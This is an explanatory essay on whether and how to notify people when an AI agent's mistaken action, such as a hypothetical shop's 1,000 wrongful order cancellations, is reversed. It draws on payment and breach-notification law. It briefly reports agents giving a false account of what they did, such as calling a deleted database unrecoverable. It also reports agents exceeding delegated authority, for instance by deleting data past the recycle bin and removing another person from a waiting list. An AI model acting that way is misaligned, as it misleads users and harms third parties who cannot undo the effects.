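# What end users should be told when an AI agent's action is reversed

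## Reversed actions, their remaining effects, and the people they touch

An AI agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also takes actions through software tools, such as cancelling a booking or changing a customer's record. Most agents are built around a language model, which reads a request, picks a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it can work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, cope with vague instructions and change things outside the conversation.

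*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer service agents, gives the agent of a simulated shop a set of written rules. The agent may cancel an order only while it is pending, and the customer must first confirm the order number and the reason. The refund then arrives immediately if the customer paid by gift card, and otherwise in five to seven business days.

AI agents sometimes make mistakes when they change people's orders, money or records, and somebody then has to reverse the action. A reversal either restores the earlier state or offsets the first action with a second one. Whether the people affected should be told, when, and in how much detail depends largely on what the reversal has put right, since some effects of the original action often remain.

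### Restoring and compensating

The simpler way to reverse an action is to restore a saved copy. If an agent deletes a customer's address, for example, staff can recover it from last night's backup. Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists arrangements that make this possible, including logs of every operation, data stores that keep old versions, and read-only backups. All of them have to be in place before the mistake happens.

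Exact restoration is a demanding standard, even with a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores that state must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Restoring an earlier version can also erase changes made since. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the testers then restored the original. The second writer's work disappeared in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later one, but when both edits fell on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. A shop that rolled its whole order database back to last night to undo a few bad cancellations would lose every order placed since.

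The other method is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a fresh charge after a mistaken refund. The idea comes from database research, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) links it to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software engineers, describes the usual procedure. The program records each step of a job and how to undo it, and if the job fails, it works back through the completed steps. The guide warns that the result may not match the starting point. For example, a customer who cancels a flight may not get the full fare back. The compensating step can also fail.

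Compensation leaves traces even when it works. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, points out that when a bank reverses a mistaken transfer, the balance is right but the record shows two transfers, the mistaken one and the one that cancels it. The site also gives the example of a letter sent by mistake, which the sender can "undo" by phoning the customer and asking them to ignore it. In that case, the reversal consists entirely of telling the customer.

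Both methods differ from restoring the agent itself to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect that has already reached the world, such as a payment. Systems that can do the last are the rarest. An agent whose memory is restored to its 9 a.m. state may have no record of a refund it sent at 10 a.m., even though the customer still has the money.

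### What a reversal leaves behind

Remaining effects are whatever a reversal does not undo, such as a delay, a fee, or a message someone has already read. For example, according to Microsoft's support page, a sender can recall an Outlook message only if the recipient has a work or school account in the same organisation and has not yet opened it. Once the recipient has opened the message, the sender can correct it or apologise, but the recipient still knows what it said.

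Payments take longer to reverse, and the reversal is harder for customers to follow. According to *Where is my customer's refund?*, a help page from the payments company Stripe, a refund can take up to ten business days to reach the customer's account. The customer may be waiting for money that the shop already regards as returned. If the shop issues the refund soon after the original charge, the charge may disappear from the bank statement, with no separate line for the refund.

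Waghmare and Sufi use these differences to sort actions into five classes. R0 actions change nothing. R1 actions meet the three conditions for exact restoration, and R2 actions can be compensated at a bounded, knowable cost. Recovering from R3 actions takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. R4 actions, which include disclosing information to outsiders, cannot be taken back. The suggested policy for R1 is "Act, then notify", so even actions that can be exactly reversed call for a notification, though the policy doesn't specify who should receive it. From R2 upwards, the agent should normally ask first, and it should never take an R4 action on its own authority.

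Classifying an action is harder than the scheme makes it look. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Of the resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the action in a less recoverable class. Part of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might have seen the change. For example, a cancelled order looks like R1 in the shop's database, but it fails the third condition once the customer has read the cancellation email, and it is R2 at best once the shop has sent the refund.

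A record of a completed reversal also doesn't prove that one took place. The recovery software in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) looks for an offsetting action for each step the agent took, and if it finds none, it treats the step as having had no side effects. This rule is convenient for a program that has to finish, but it is a poor basis for telling a customer that everything is back to normal. Often nobody knows whether a fix exists. Of 129 errors that agents made on test tasks, *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) demonstrated a fix for 57, proved one impossible for 15 and could not settle the other 57.

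### An invented example: 1,000 cancelled orders

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's AI agent wrongly cancels 1,000 orders, and the shop reverses the cancellations six hours later. It restores 900 orders with no known effect on the customers. Another 80 arrive two days late. The shop had already refunded the last 20, so it charges those customers again, and the second charge costs them overdraft fees.

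The fees arise because the correction reaches the customer's account before the refund does. Suppose a customer paid $80 for an order and has $50 left in the bank. The agent mistakenly issues an $80 refund, which will take about a week to arrive. The shop corrects the mistake by charging the customer $80, which leaves the account immediately. The balance drops to minus $30, and the bank adds a fee. When the refund arrives, the balance returns to $50, less the fee. The shop's books are correct at the end of the day, with one payment received for one order, but they don't include the customer's bank fee.

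The phrase "no known effect" needs similar care. The shop knows that it restored the 900 orders, but not whether a customer noticed the cancellation at lunchtime and bought the same thing elsewhere. As far as the shop can tell, the 900 are near misses, meaning errors that someone caught or undid before they caused harm, but a few may have caused harm that the shop can't see.

### Reversed actions and flagged ones

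A flagged action is one that a person or monitoring system has held or marked as possibly wrong, and whose review is not finished. Suppose a member of the shop's staff had noticed the surge of cancellations in the fourth hour and marked them for checking. For the next two hours, the shop would have had 1,000 flagged actions and no reversals. Microsoft's guide allows for this state, since a program can start compensating automatically in clear, low-risk cases and pause for a human decision when the case is ambiguous or the stakes are high.

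What the shop can truthfully tell a customer depends on whether the cancellation has been reversed or is still under review. After a reversal, it can say that the order was cancelled by mistake and is now back. During a review, it can say only that it is checking the cancellation, since the customer may really have asked to cancel. A message sent at that stage may need a follow-up with the outcome. But waiting until the review ends causes problems if the cancellation is already having effects, as it is once a refund is on its way. If the system holds an action before it takes effect, the customer may experience nothing worse than a slow reply.

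### Who is affected, and who could tell them

The user is the person who gives the agent its task or deals with it directly. An affected person is anyone whose money, records, access or plans the action changed, whether or not they used the agent. A customer who asks a shop's chat agent to cancel an order is both. In the invented case, the user is the employee who gave the agent its task, and the 1,000 customers are affected people who never dealt with it directly.

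People affected by an agent's action may not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 products they examined. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of someone who receives an email that an agent wrote on another person's behalf. The recipient is affected but may not know that software sent it. For company agents with access to many tools, the same paper calls finding and notifying everyone affected a "non-trivial engineering and governance challenge". An agent that can write to the order system, the mailing list and the accounts may affect people who are not all listed in any one record.

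The agent itself could send the notice, meaning a message telling an affected person that an agent took an action and that the action has since been reversed or flagged. The agent is already talking to the user and can tell them at once. In their customer-service tests, Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent tells the user about the error. But that conversation reaches only the user, not anyone else the action affected. Vanlightly also warns that whatever caused the mistake may spoil the agent's attempt to repair it. It could also make the agent's account of events wrong. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recalls a coding agent that wrongly told its user a deleted database was beyond recovery.

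The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work with its customers or staff, is usually better placed to reach affected people because it has their addresses and purchase records. Often it is also the only one that can answer their questions. Stripe tells shoppers that it can discuss a refund only with the business that sold the goods, so a customer wondering where the $80 went has to ask the shop. However, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's later effects can be invisible to the company running it, and the overdraft fees are a small example.

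The developer, the company that builds the model or agent, might see the same fault at fifty shops when each shop sees only its own. It is also more likely to be able to explain the cause, but it often won't know who the shops' customers are. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product in which neither side can fully see what the other contributed. Their evidence suggests that such platforms generally leave it to the business to tell people they are dealing with an AI. It would probably work for the developer to inform the deployer and the deployer to inform the customer, though the notice would be limited by what the two companies tell each other.

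### A taxonomy of failures between people and agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues give the broadest account so far of how these situations go wrong. They searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents for cases involving agents, checked each candidate against its news sources, and kept 695 in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people. They defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and a single incident could count under several.

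They also coded how much the system did on its own. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each of the system's actions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched.

| Stage | Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 |
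| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
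| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

Limited visibility means that users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. At low autonomy, usually only a single action was hidden. For example, a voice assistant sent a couple's private conversation to an acquaintance, and the couple found out only because the acquaintance told them. At high autonomy, a whole stretch of work could be hidden. A notice directly addresses this kind of failure because it gives users the information they lack.

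The category "no effective repair" covers cases where the affected person cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. With chatbots, the problem was usually a false statement that reappeared after it was removed or that the company would not correct. Some actions by more autonomous agents destroyed the means of recovery, such as a deletion that bypassed the recycle bin. Others affected people who were not using the agent. One agent, while trying out a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore their place. A notice would not have restored it either, but it would have let the member complain to the gym, which might have put them back on the list.

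Wang and colleagues observe that the person harmed often had no way of interacting with the agent, while disclosure and repair normally happen through such interaction. This is their most useful point for notices, because a good message on the user's screen can leave that person uninformed.

The counts are weak evidence because they describe what reached the press. They probably over-represent severe cases, consumer products and English-language reporting, and they seldom include failures that organisations caught internally. The collections would miss an event like the shop's 1,000 cancellations, which were reversed within six hours. The taxonomy is therefore good evidence of the ways repair can fail, but it provides almost no evidence of how often unpublicised reversals succeed.

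### Three views on who should be told

The most open view is that the shop should tell all 1,000 customers, because the agent changed something of theirs and they may know of effects the shop cannot see. Others would set a notice threshold, a level of harm or risk above which the shop must tell a person. The shop would then tell the 20 customers with fees, perhaps the 80 with late parcels, and probably not the other 900. Another view is that a notice should stick to what the customer needs and leave out much of the cause and how the shop found the error.

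## The case for telling everyone affected

On the most open view, the shop should write to all 1,000 customers, including the 900 whose orders it restored with no known effect. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) come close to this view in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, holding that accountability for agents must include "people who never saw the prompt, never operated the interface". These people should get notice of the action, a reference number for it, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to have the action corrected.

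Shi and DiFranzo are concerned with consequential actions, and they accept that low-stakes steps may need much less. The full version of the view drops that limit and holds that users should be told whenever an agent changed something of theirs, however minor the company considers the change.

### Honesty about what happened

Medicine has long-standing rules on admitting mistakes. The American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics directs physicians to disclose an error, explain the harm it did or could have done, and give patients the information they need to decide about further care. In Britain, the regulators of doctors and nurses impose a professional duty of candour, which requires them to be open and honest when something goes wrong with a patient's care and causes, or could have caused, harm or distress.

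The reasoning behind both is that the facts concern the patient's own body, so the clinician has no right to decide alone that they don't matter. This argument doesn't depend on whether patients want to hear the facts, or on how disclosure affects trust and lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to the shop. The order and the money belong to the customer, so the party that made the mistake has no right to decide alone that it did no harm.

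The comparison with medicine has limits, because patients trust doctors with their health, which matters far more than a parcel, and can rarely judge the care for themselves. The argument applies best when an agent acts in someone's name, for example by sending an email as them or spending their money, because that person may have to answer for the result.

### Effects that only the customer can see

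A company can search its own records, but many of the effects that remain after a reversal don't appear there. The shop's books balanced even though 20 customers had paid overdraft fees. If an employer pays wages twice and takes the second payment back, it sees two entries that cancel out, but a worker who has already spent the money may have a rent payment fail.

A notice can therefore help find harm as well as report it. Suppose nine of the 900 customers saw the cancellation and bought the same thing elsewhere. The shop can't identify them from its order database, so it has to ask all 900. The other 891 get a message they didn't need, which is critics' main objection to universal notice.

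### Contesting an action

People cannot dispute an action they don't know about. Shi and DiFranzo examined how far published accounts of agents provide for disputes. They collected 63 public documents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents with enough detail to show how an agent runs.

For each document, one coder marked each function on a list as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. Recovery counted as present only if it included a way to undo, offset, pause or repair an effect in the outside world, so an agent that only retried the task didn't qualify. Contestability required a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review wasn't enough.

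| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or logs | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The only clear case of contestability was a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, and it didn't describe a working agent. Yet 30 of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties.

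These counts support only the claim that people who write about agents explain what an agent can do much more fully than how an outsider could object. They don't show that companies lack complaint procedures, because researchers have little reason to describe a customer service desk in a paper, and a company may set out its procedures in its terms or support pages. Also, no second coder checked the ratings.

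Shi and DiFranzo propose that people affected by an agent they did not delegate to should receive notice and an external action identifier, a reference number they can use without seeing the agent's logs. Without these, they write, such people "cannot even locate the process to contest". The gym member who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's agent would have had a number to quote. The notice need only cover the action that involved that person, and the company should keep the matching record long enough for them to discover the problem and respond. Shi and DiFranzo don't want companies to log everything, because fuller logs can expose workers' and customers' private data.

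A reversal can itself be a mistake, so the people affected may still have reason to contest it. If a few of the 1,000 customers had really asked to cancel, the shop's bulk restoration has reinstated orders they didn't want.

### Being told and finding out

Even if the shop says nothing, customers often discover errors through an automatic email or an odd line on a bank statement. They may then conclude that the shop hid the mistake.

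Let *t* be the trust the shop loses by telling a customer about an error, *c* the trust it loses if the customer discovers that the error was concealed, and *p* the chance of discovery. Silence loses the shop *pc* in trust on average, so telling is better whenever *p* is greater than *t/c*. If a discovered concealment loses five times as much trust as an admission, the shop should tell customers once the chance of discovery passes one in five. With 1,000 customers, discovery is more likely than it looks, because one person who posts a screenshot can alert the rest.

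This argument appeals to the company's own interest, so it gives no reason to tell users when discovery is very unlikely. The argument from honesty still applies in that case.

### Rules that already require notice

Payment networks and securities markets had rules for correcting mistakes long before AI agents existed, and some of those rules require notice. Nacha writes the rules for the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network that carries payroll, bill payments and other transfers between bank accounts. Nacha's *ACH Risk Management Proposals 2023* (2023) reproduces the notice requirement in full. EPCOR's *ACH Quick Reference Guide for Corporate Users* (2026), a payments association's summary of the current rules, confirms that the requirement is still in force.

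Regulation E governs disputes over US consumers' electronic transfers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes its procedures in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*. For share trading, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* lets FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancel trades made away from an exchange at plainly mistaken prices. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-04*, several self-regulatory organisations adopted such rules in a joint market-wide effort.

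| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for notice | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH reversal | A company reverses a mistaken transfer | The day the reversal settles | The reversal and the reason for it |
| Regulation E, provisional credit | A bank credits a disputed sum while it investigates | Two business days after the credit | Amount and date |
| Regulation E, result | The bank finishes investigating | Three business days | The result, with a written explanation if the bank finds no error or a different one |
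| Regulation E, withdrawal of the credit | The bank takes the credit back | When it debits the account, or five business days ahead | Amount and date, and a promise to honour certain payments for five business days |
| FINRA cancellation | An officer declares a trade void | As soon as practicable | Not specified |

The duty to notify people of ACH reversals is the closest model for universal notice, because it applies to any amount, whether or not anyone was harmed. It requires only a reasonable attempt to reach the person. A company may reverse a transfer only for listed mistakes, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, account or date, and only within five banking days after the original settles. It must also label the entry "REVERSAL" and keep its own name recognisable, so a customer who misses the message may still see the reversal on their bank statement.

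The ACH rules also show why notice matters for disputes. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* explains that a consumer's bank can send back an improper reversal, such as one made because the company had failed to fund the original payment. The bank first needs a signed statement from the consumer, and its deadline is roughly 60 days after the reversal settled, whether or not the consumer knows about the reversal.

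The duty to notify is less clear for large mistakes. A separate section covers reversing a whole file of payments, such as a payroll sent twice. It requires the company to act within 24 hours of discovering the error but does not itself require notice. An employer that pays 1,000 workers twice could therefore argue that it does not have to try to tell them, although it would clearly have to try if it had paid only one worker twice.

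Under Regulation E, the process starts when a consumer reports an error, no later than 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it. The bank normally has 10 business days to decide. It can usually take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount in the meantime, and longer for some transfers, including debit card purchases in shops. The notice of that credit resembles a notice about a flagged action, since the customer learns of a change the bank may later undo.

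If the bank takes back the credit, for five business days it must honour cheques and preauthorised payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees. A similar duty on the shop would have helped the 20 customers it charged a second time, because a warning with the date of the charge would have let them move money into their accounts first.

According to the official commentary, the procedures apply when a consumer reports an error, "and not when the financial institution itself discovers and corrects an error". A bank that finds and corrects its own mistake therefore owes the customer no notice under this section. Benton (2025) notes in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, a Federal Reserve guide, that a 2016 rule extended the regulation to prepaid accounts.

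FINRA decides whether to cancel a trade by how far its price lies from a reference price, usually that of the last sale. Outside normal trading hours, the threshold is 20% for shares priced up to $25, 10% for those up to $50 and 6% above that. An officer can act without a complaint, generally within 30 minutes of learning of the trade. The affected parties can usually appeal.

Under an earlier version of the rule, the Nasdaq market could cancel a trade only after a brokerage firm complained. According to an account of the 1998 changes published by FINRA, this left Nasdaq unable to cancel some trades because the parties hadn't yet noticed a problem. Today FINRA can cancel such trades without a complaint, but it must tell each party. Without that notice, a trader whose sale was cancelled would still hold the position without knowing it, and may already have used the expected proceeds to buy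 something else.

Trading firms differ on whether they commit to telling those affected while a trade is still under review. CODA Markets, a trading venue, promises in its *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy* to notify the other side of a disputed trade, generally within 30 minutes. Instinet, a broker, says in its *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy* that it "may" tell clients about a review, but it commits to telling the parties the outcome promptly.

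### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

None of these duties depends on whether a person or software made the mistake. If a company's agent sends a duplicate ACH payment and the company reverses it, the company has to try to tell the recipient. But the definitions of error are narrow. If a shopper's agent buys the wrong printer from the right shop at the listed price, the payment is not an ACH error, because the shop charged what it meant to charge. For the same reason, FINRA's price test doesn't cover an investor whose agent buys the wrong company's shares at the market price.

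Regulation E covers "unauthorized" transfers, and banks and their critics disagree about whether an agent's mistaken purchase is one. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026), banks treat the agent like a friend the customer has lent a card to, and hold the customer responsible. The article's main source is the chief executive of Nametag, an identity-verification company with an interest in the problem. The article names American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money.

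At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The same article notes that shoppers can dispute credit card purchases on different grounds from debit card purchases. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were taking more interest in how banks assign liability for agents. Major banks are trying to keep agents out of customer accounts, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

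This dispute strengthens the case for notice. As long as customers bear the loss, they need to know about a wrong purchase early enough to return the goods or challenge the charge. A customer who reports the purchase as unauthorised should at least get an investigation, and a written explanation if the bank rejects the claim. But if the agent cancels the purchase and the shop issues a refund, nobody reports an error, so Regulation E does not require a notice. The customer then depends on the agent or the shop to explain what happened. PYMNTS also observes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A notice stating both the instruction and the purchase would give each side evidence.

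### An error undone in four seconds

Universal notice is hardest to justify when nobody saw the error. Suppose an agent cancels an order and an automatic check restores it four seconds later. In between, no email goes out, no refund starts, and the warehouse system doesn't read the record.

Most of the arguments for notice don't apply here. The customer has no remaining effects to report and nothing to contest, and is very unlikely to find out. Only the argument from honesty still applies, and even medicine doesn't require disclosure in comparable cases. The British guidance on candour lets clinicians decide whether to tell patients about near misses, and acknowledges that hearing about a harmless incident may distress or confuse a patient for no good reason.

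The financial rules support the same conclusion. Regulation E exempts errors that a bank finds and corrects itself. A company that spots a mistake before sending an ACH payment can fix the file and has no reversal to report. FINRA must notify traders who hadn't noticed an error, but those traders already knew about the trade and could have acted on it.

Defenders of universal notice have one good reply, which is that the company is judging its own case. To say that nobody saw the change, it has to rule out every person and program with access to the record, and software can read a record in much less than four seconds. A company that has to establish this before withholding notice will wrongly withhold it less often than one that considers only how quickly the action was reversed.

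A line in the customer's order history would address most of this concern. It could give a reference number and the times of the cancellation and restoration, so the company would hide nothing and the customer wouldn't have to read a message. A direct message makes sense when someone outside the company could have seen or acted on the change, or when the company can't rule that out. The shop should therefore write to all 900 customers whose orders it restored, because the orders were cancelled for six hours, long enough for some customers to notice and buy elsewhere.

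## The case for telling fewer people, or telling them less

Writing to all 900 customers with restored orders would cost the shop very little. Most of the burden would fall on the customers, who would each have to open a message and work out whether it matters. That burden is the main argument for a notice threshold. Some critics worry more about the contents of the notices than their number, because a full account of how a company caught an error can show a fraudster how to avoid detection.

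### Why set a threshold

Suppose a household's own agents and those of its bank, employer and shops together reverse ten small actions a day. At a minute per notice, the household would spend about 60 hours a year reading about mistakes, nearly all of them already fixed. The reader could easily miss the one message that warns of a second charge about to overdraw an account. Each company can think its own notice is reasonable because it doesn't see the other nine. A legal threshold for sending notices limits the total across all companies, which no single company can do.

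Notices can also worry people for no benefit. A customer who learns that an agent cancelled and then restored their repeat prescription may spend the evening checking their other orders, all of which are fine. The company could add that the customer needn't do anything, but someone who has just learned of one mistake has some reason to doubt this.

A threshold may also encourage faster repairs. If the duty to notify users lapses once the danger has passed, a company can avoid an embarrassing message by fixing the problem promptly. It has no such incentive if it must send the same notice whether it repairs the damage within an hour or never. However, a threshold could also tempt the company to decide too early that the danger has passed.

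### Thresholds in data breach law

Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest legal model. It requires an organisation to tell individuals about a breach of their personal data only if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. Even then, the organisation does not have to contact them if encryption made the data unreadable to outsiders, or if the organisation has since taken steps that make that high risk unlikely. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

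In its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation among the harms to consider. The guidelines also describe a lower threshold for reporting than for telling the people affected. An organisation must report a breach to the regulator unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

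The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental loss and alteration of data as well as theft. An agent that wrongly overwrites customer records may therefore cause a breach. Lawyers could dispute, though, whether an agent working within its permissions has breached security.

CookieLawInfo, a site about privacy compliance, summarises two examples that come close to a reversal. Both involve ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. In one, the attacker copies nothing and the company soon restores its data from a backup, so it has no duty to tell its customers or the regulator. In the other, a hospital also has backups, but patient data is unavailable for several days, so the hospital must tell the regulator and the patients. Both organisations got their data back, but their duties differed because of what could have happened to people in the meantime.

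On this test, the shop would probably not have to contact the 900 customers whose orders it restored or the 80 whose parcels came late. It might not even have to contact the 20 who were charged overdraft fees, since a small financial loss is not obviously a high risk to anyone's rights. A threshold for agents would have to be lower than the GDPR's to cover the customers who most clearly need a notice.

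In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the GDPR's threshold for reporting breaches to the regulator to high risk, which is already the threshold for telling individuals. The proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would not change the duty to tell individuals. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It could affect individuals indirectly, because Article 34, reproduced in Algolia's *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, lets a regulator order an organisation to tell people about a breach. A regulator that receives fewer reports will find fewer cases in which to use that power.

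The breach rule under HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), a US health privacy law, treats an improper use or disclosure of unsecured health information as a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation has to weigh at least four things: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who it was disclosed to, whether that person actually obtained or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

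The Department of Health and Human Services, which writes the rule, gave the example of an organisation that recovers a stolen laptop. If a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the organisation can conclude that no outsider obtained the information. The shop's equivalent would be logs showing that no customer, warehouse or bank saw the cancellation.

Until 2013 the HIPAA rule required notice only if there was a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. The department replaced that test with one that makes organisations justify not giving notice, partly because it feared that some were requiring a higher risk of harm than it had intended.

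State data breach laws differ on whether a business must notify people when harm is unlikely. *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Bisogni, 2016) compared the 47 state laws then in force. California had no harm test, so a business had to notify residents if someone obtained their unencrypted data without authority. Some other states excused a business that had analysed the risk and found harm unlikely. Florida has such an exemption, but the business must consult law enforcement, put its finding in writing and send it to the state.

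Bisogni also describes a 2015 federal proposal that would have dropped the duty to notify where there was no reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm. Consumer groups and state attorneys general were concerned because it would have overridden stronger state laws. A purely financial test would also exclude other kinds of harm, such as a birthday present arriving late.

| Rule | Starting point | What removes the duty to tell individuals | Check on the organisation's judgement |
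|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 34 | Notice if high risk is likely | Encryption, or later measures that remove the high risk | The regulator can order notice |
| HIPAA | Notice after improper use or disclosure | An assessment showing a low probability of compromise | The organisation bears the burden of proof |
| California | Notice if someone obtains unencrypted data without authority | Encryption, or good-faith access by an employee | The attorney general must hear of breaches affecting more than 500 residents |
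| Florida | Notice after a breach | A finding that identity theft or financial harm is unlikely | The business sends its written finding to the state |
| 2015 federal proposal | Notice after a breach | No reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm | Federal and state enforcement |

In all these systems, the organisation that suffered or caused the breach makes the first assessment of how serious it was. Bisogni suggested that organisations might be under-reporting breaches, and wanted stricter rules on the content of notices so that firms couldn't play down the risk. HIPAA's presumption and Florida's written finding address part of this problem without requiring notice to everyone. A rule for agents could borrow both, so that the shop would have to justify its silence about a restored order in a written finding that a regulator could inspect.

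### The threshold applied to 900 restored orders

Suppose the shop checks the 900 restored orders for harm, clears all of them, and is wrong about 2%. Eighteen customers have then suffered harm that nobody has fixed, and the shop writes to all 900 to find them. If each notice takes a minute to read, the customers spend 900 minutes reading. If all 18 respond, that is 50 minutes of reading for each case found. If only a tenth of the 18 respond, the shop can expect to hear from about two people, and the reading time rises to 500 minutes per case.

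Let *m* be the minutes it takes to read a notice, *h* the share of recipients with undiscovered harm, and *r* the share of those harmed who respond. Recipients together spend *m*/(*hr*) minutes reading for each case of harm found. This figure doesn't depend on the number of customers, so a shop with nine million restored orders faces the same trade-off as one with 900.

Whether 500 minutes is too much depends on the harm. If an hour of a customer's time is worth $20, then 50 minutes cost about $17 and 500 minutes about $167. When the typical harm is an $80 duplicate purchase that the shop would refund if it knew, the notices are worth sending if everyone responds but not if only a tenth do. They break even when about a fifth respond. For a missed rent payment that leads to $300 in charges, they are worth sending even if only a tenth respond. The threshold for sending notices should therefore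 depend on how bad the undiscovered harm could be as well as how likely it is.

The case for writing to everyone is weaker if the shop's own check is better. If the check missed harm in only 0.2% of orders, finding each case would take 500 minutes at full response and 5,000 if a tenth of customers responded. Writing to some customers is easier to justify if the shop can target those more likely to have been harmed. Suppose 300 of the 900 customers opened the cancellation email, including 16 of the 18 with hidden harm. Writing only to those 300 would take about 19 minutes per case at full response. It would miss the other two, who perhaps saw the cancellation in the shop's app instead of opening the email.

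The result also depends on the length of the notice. A short message with a clear subject line takes less than a minute to read. If customers can read it in ten seconds, the original figures fall from 50 and 500 minutes to about 8 and 83. Companies that write long notices therefore add to the reading time that a threshold is meant to reduce.

The calculation leaves out the worry a notice can cause, and the chance that someone who reads a pointless notice will ignore the next one. Both are reasons for a threshold. But it also counts a notice as useful only if it uncovers harm, which leaves out the view that customers have a right to know what happened to their orders.

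### Details that help the wrong reader

A detailed explanation of a reversal can help dishonest customers avoid detection. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, an agent issues a refund, and the shop later reverses it. If the notice explains that the shop reviews claims above $200 from accounts less than 30 days old, the customer can claim $199 next time or wait a month. A notice that gave only the amount, the date of the new charge and a way to object would be almost as useful to an honest customer, while revealing much less about how to avoid review.

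This argument applies mainly to disclosing how the company found the error. It is a weak reason to withhold details of the person's own case, such as the price they paid, which they usually know already. It applies to some causes of error but not others. Telling customers that an agent misread the returns policy helps nobody cheat, but quoting the exact message that tricked the agent might let others repeat the trick.

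Money laundering law restricts disclosure the most. US banks must file suspicious activity reports with the government, and federal law forbids them to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, because a launderer who knew could move the money before investigators acted. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the customer's own transactions. If a bank's AI agent freezes a transfer and staff later release it, the bank can tell the customer about the delay and the release, but not about any report it filed.

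In practice, banks have to keep this silence with innocent customers too. If banks assured every unreported customer that they had filed no report, a customer who received no assurance could infer that the bank had reported them. Any company that hides how it detects fraud faces a similar problem. It has to send much the same wording to people it suspects and people it doesn't, so honest customers get vaguer explanations than they otherwise would.

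The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broad duty to explain, with narrow exceptions. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons covering the facts it relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal. The statement may identify the person who reported the post only where strictly necessary.

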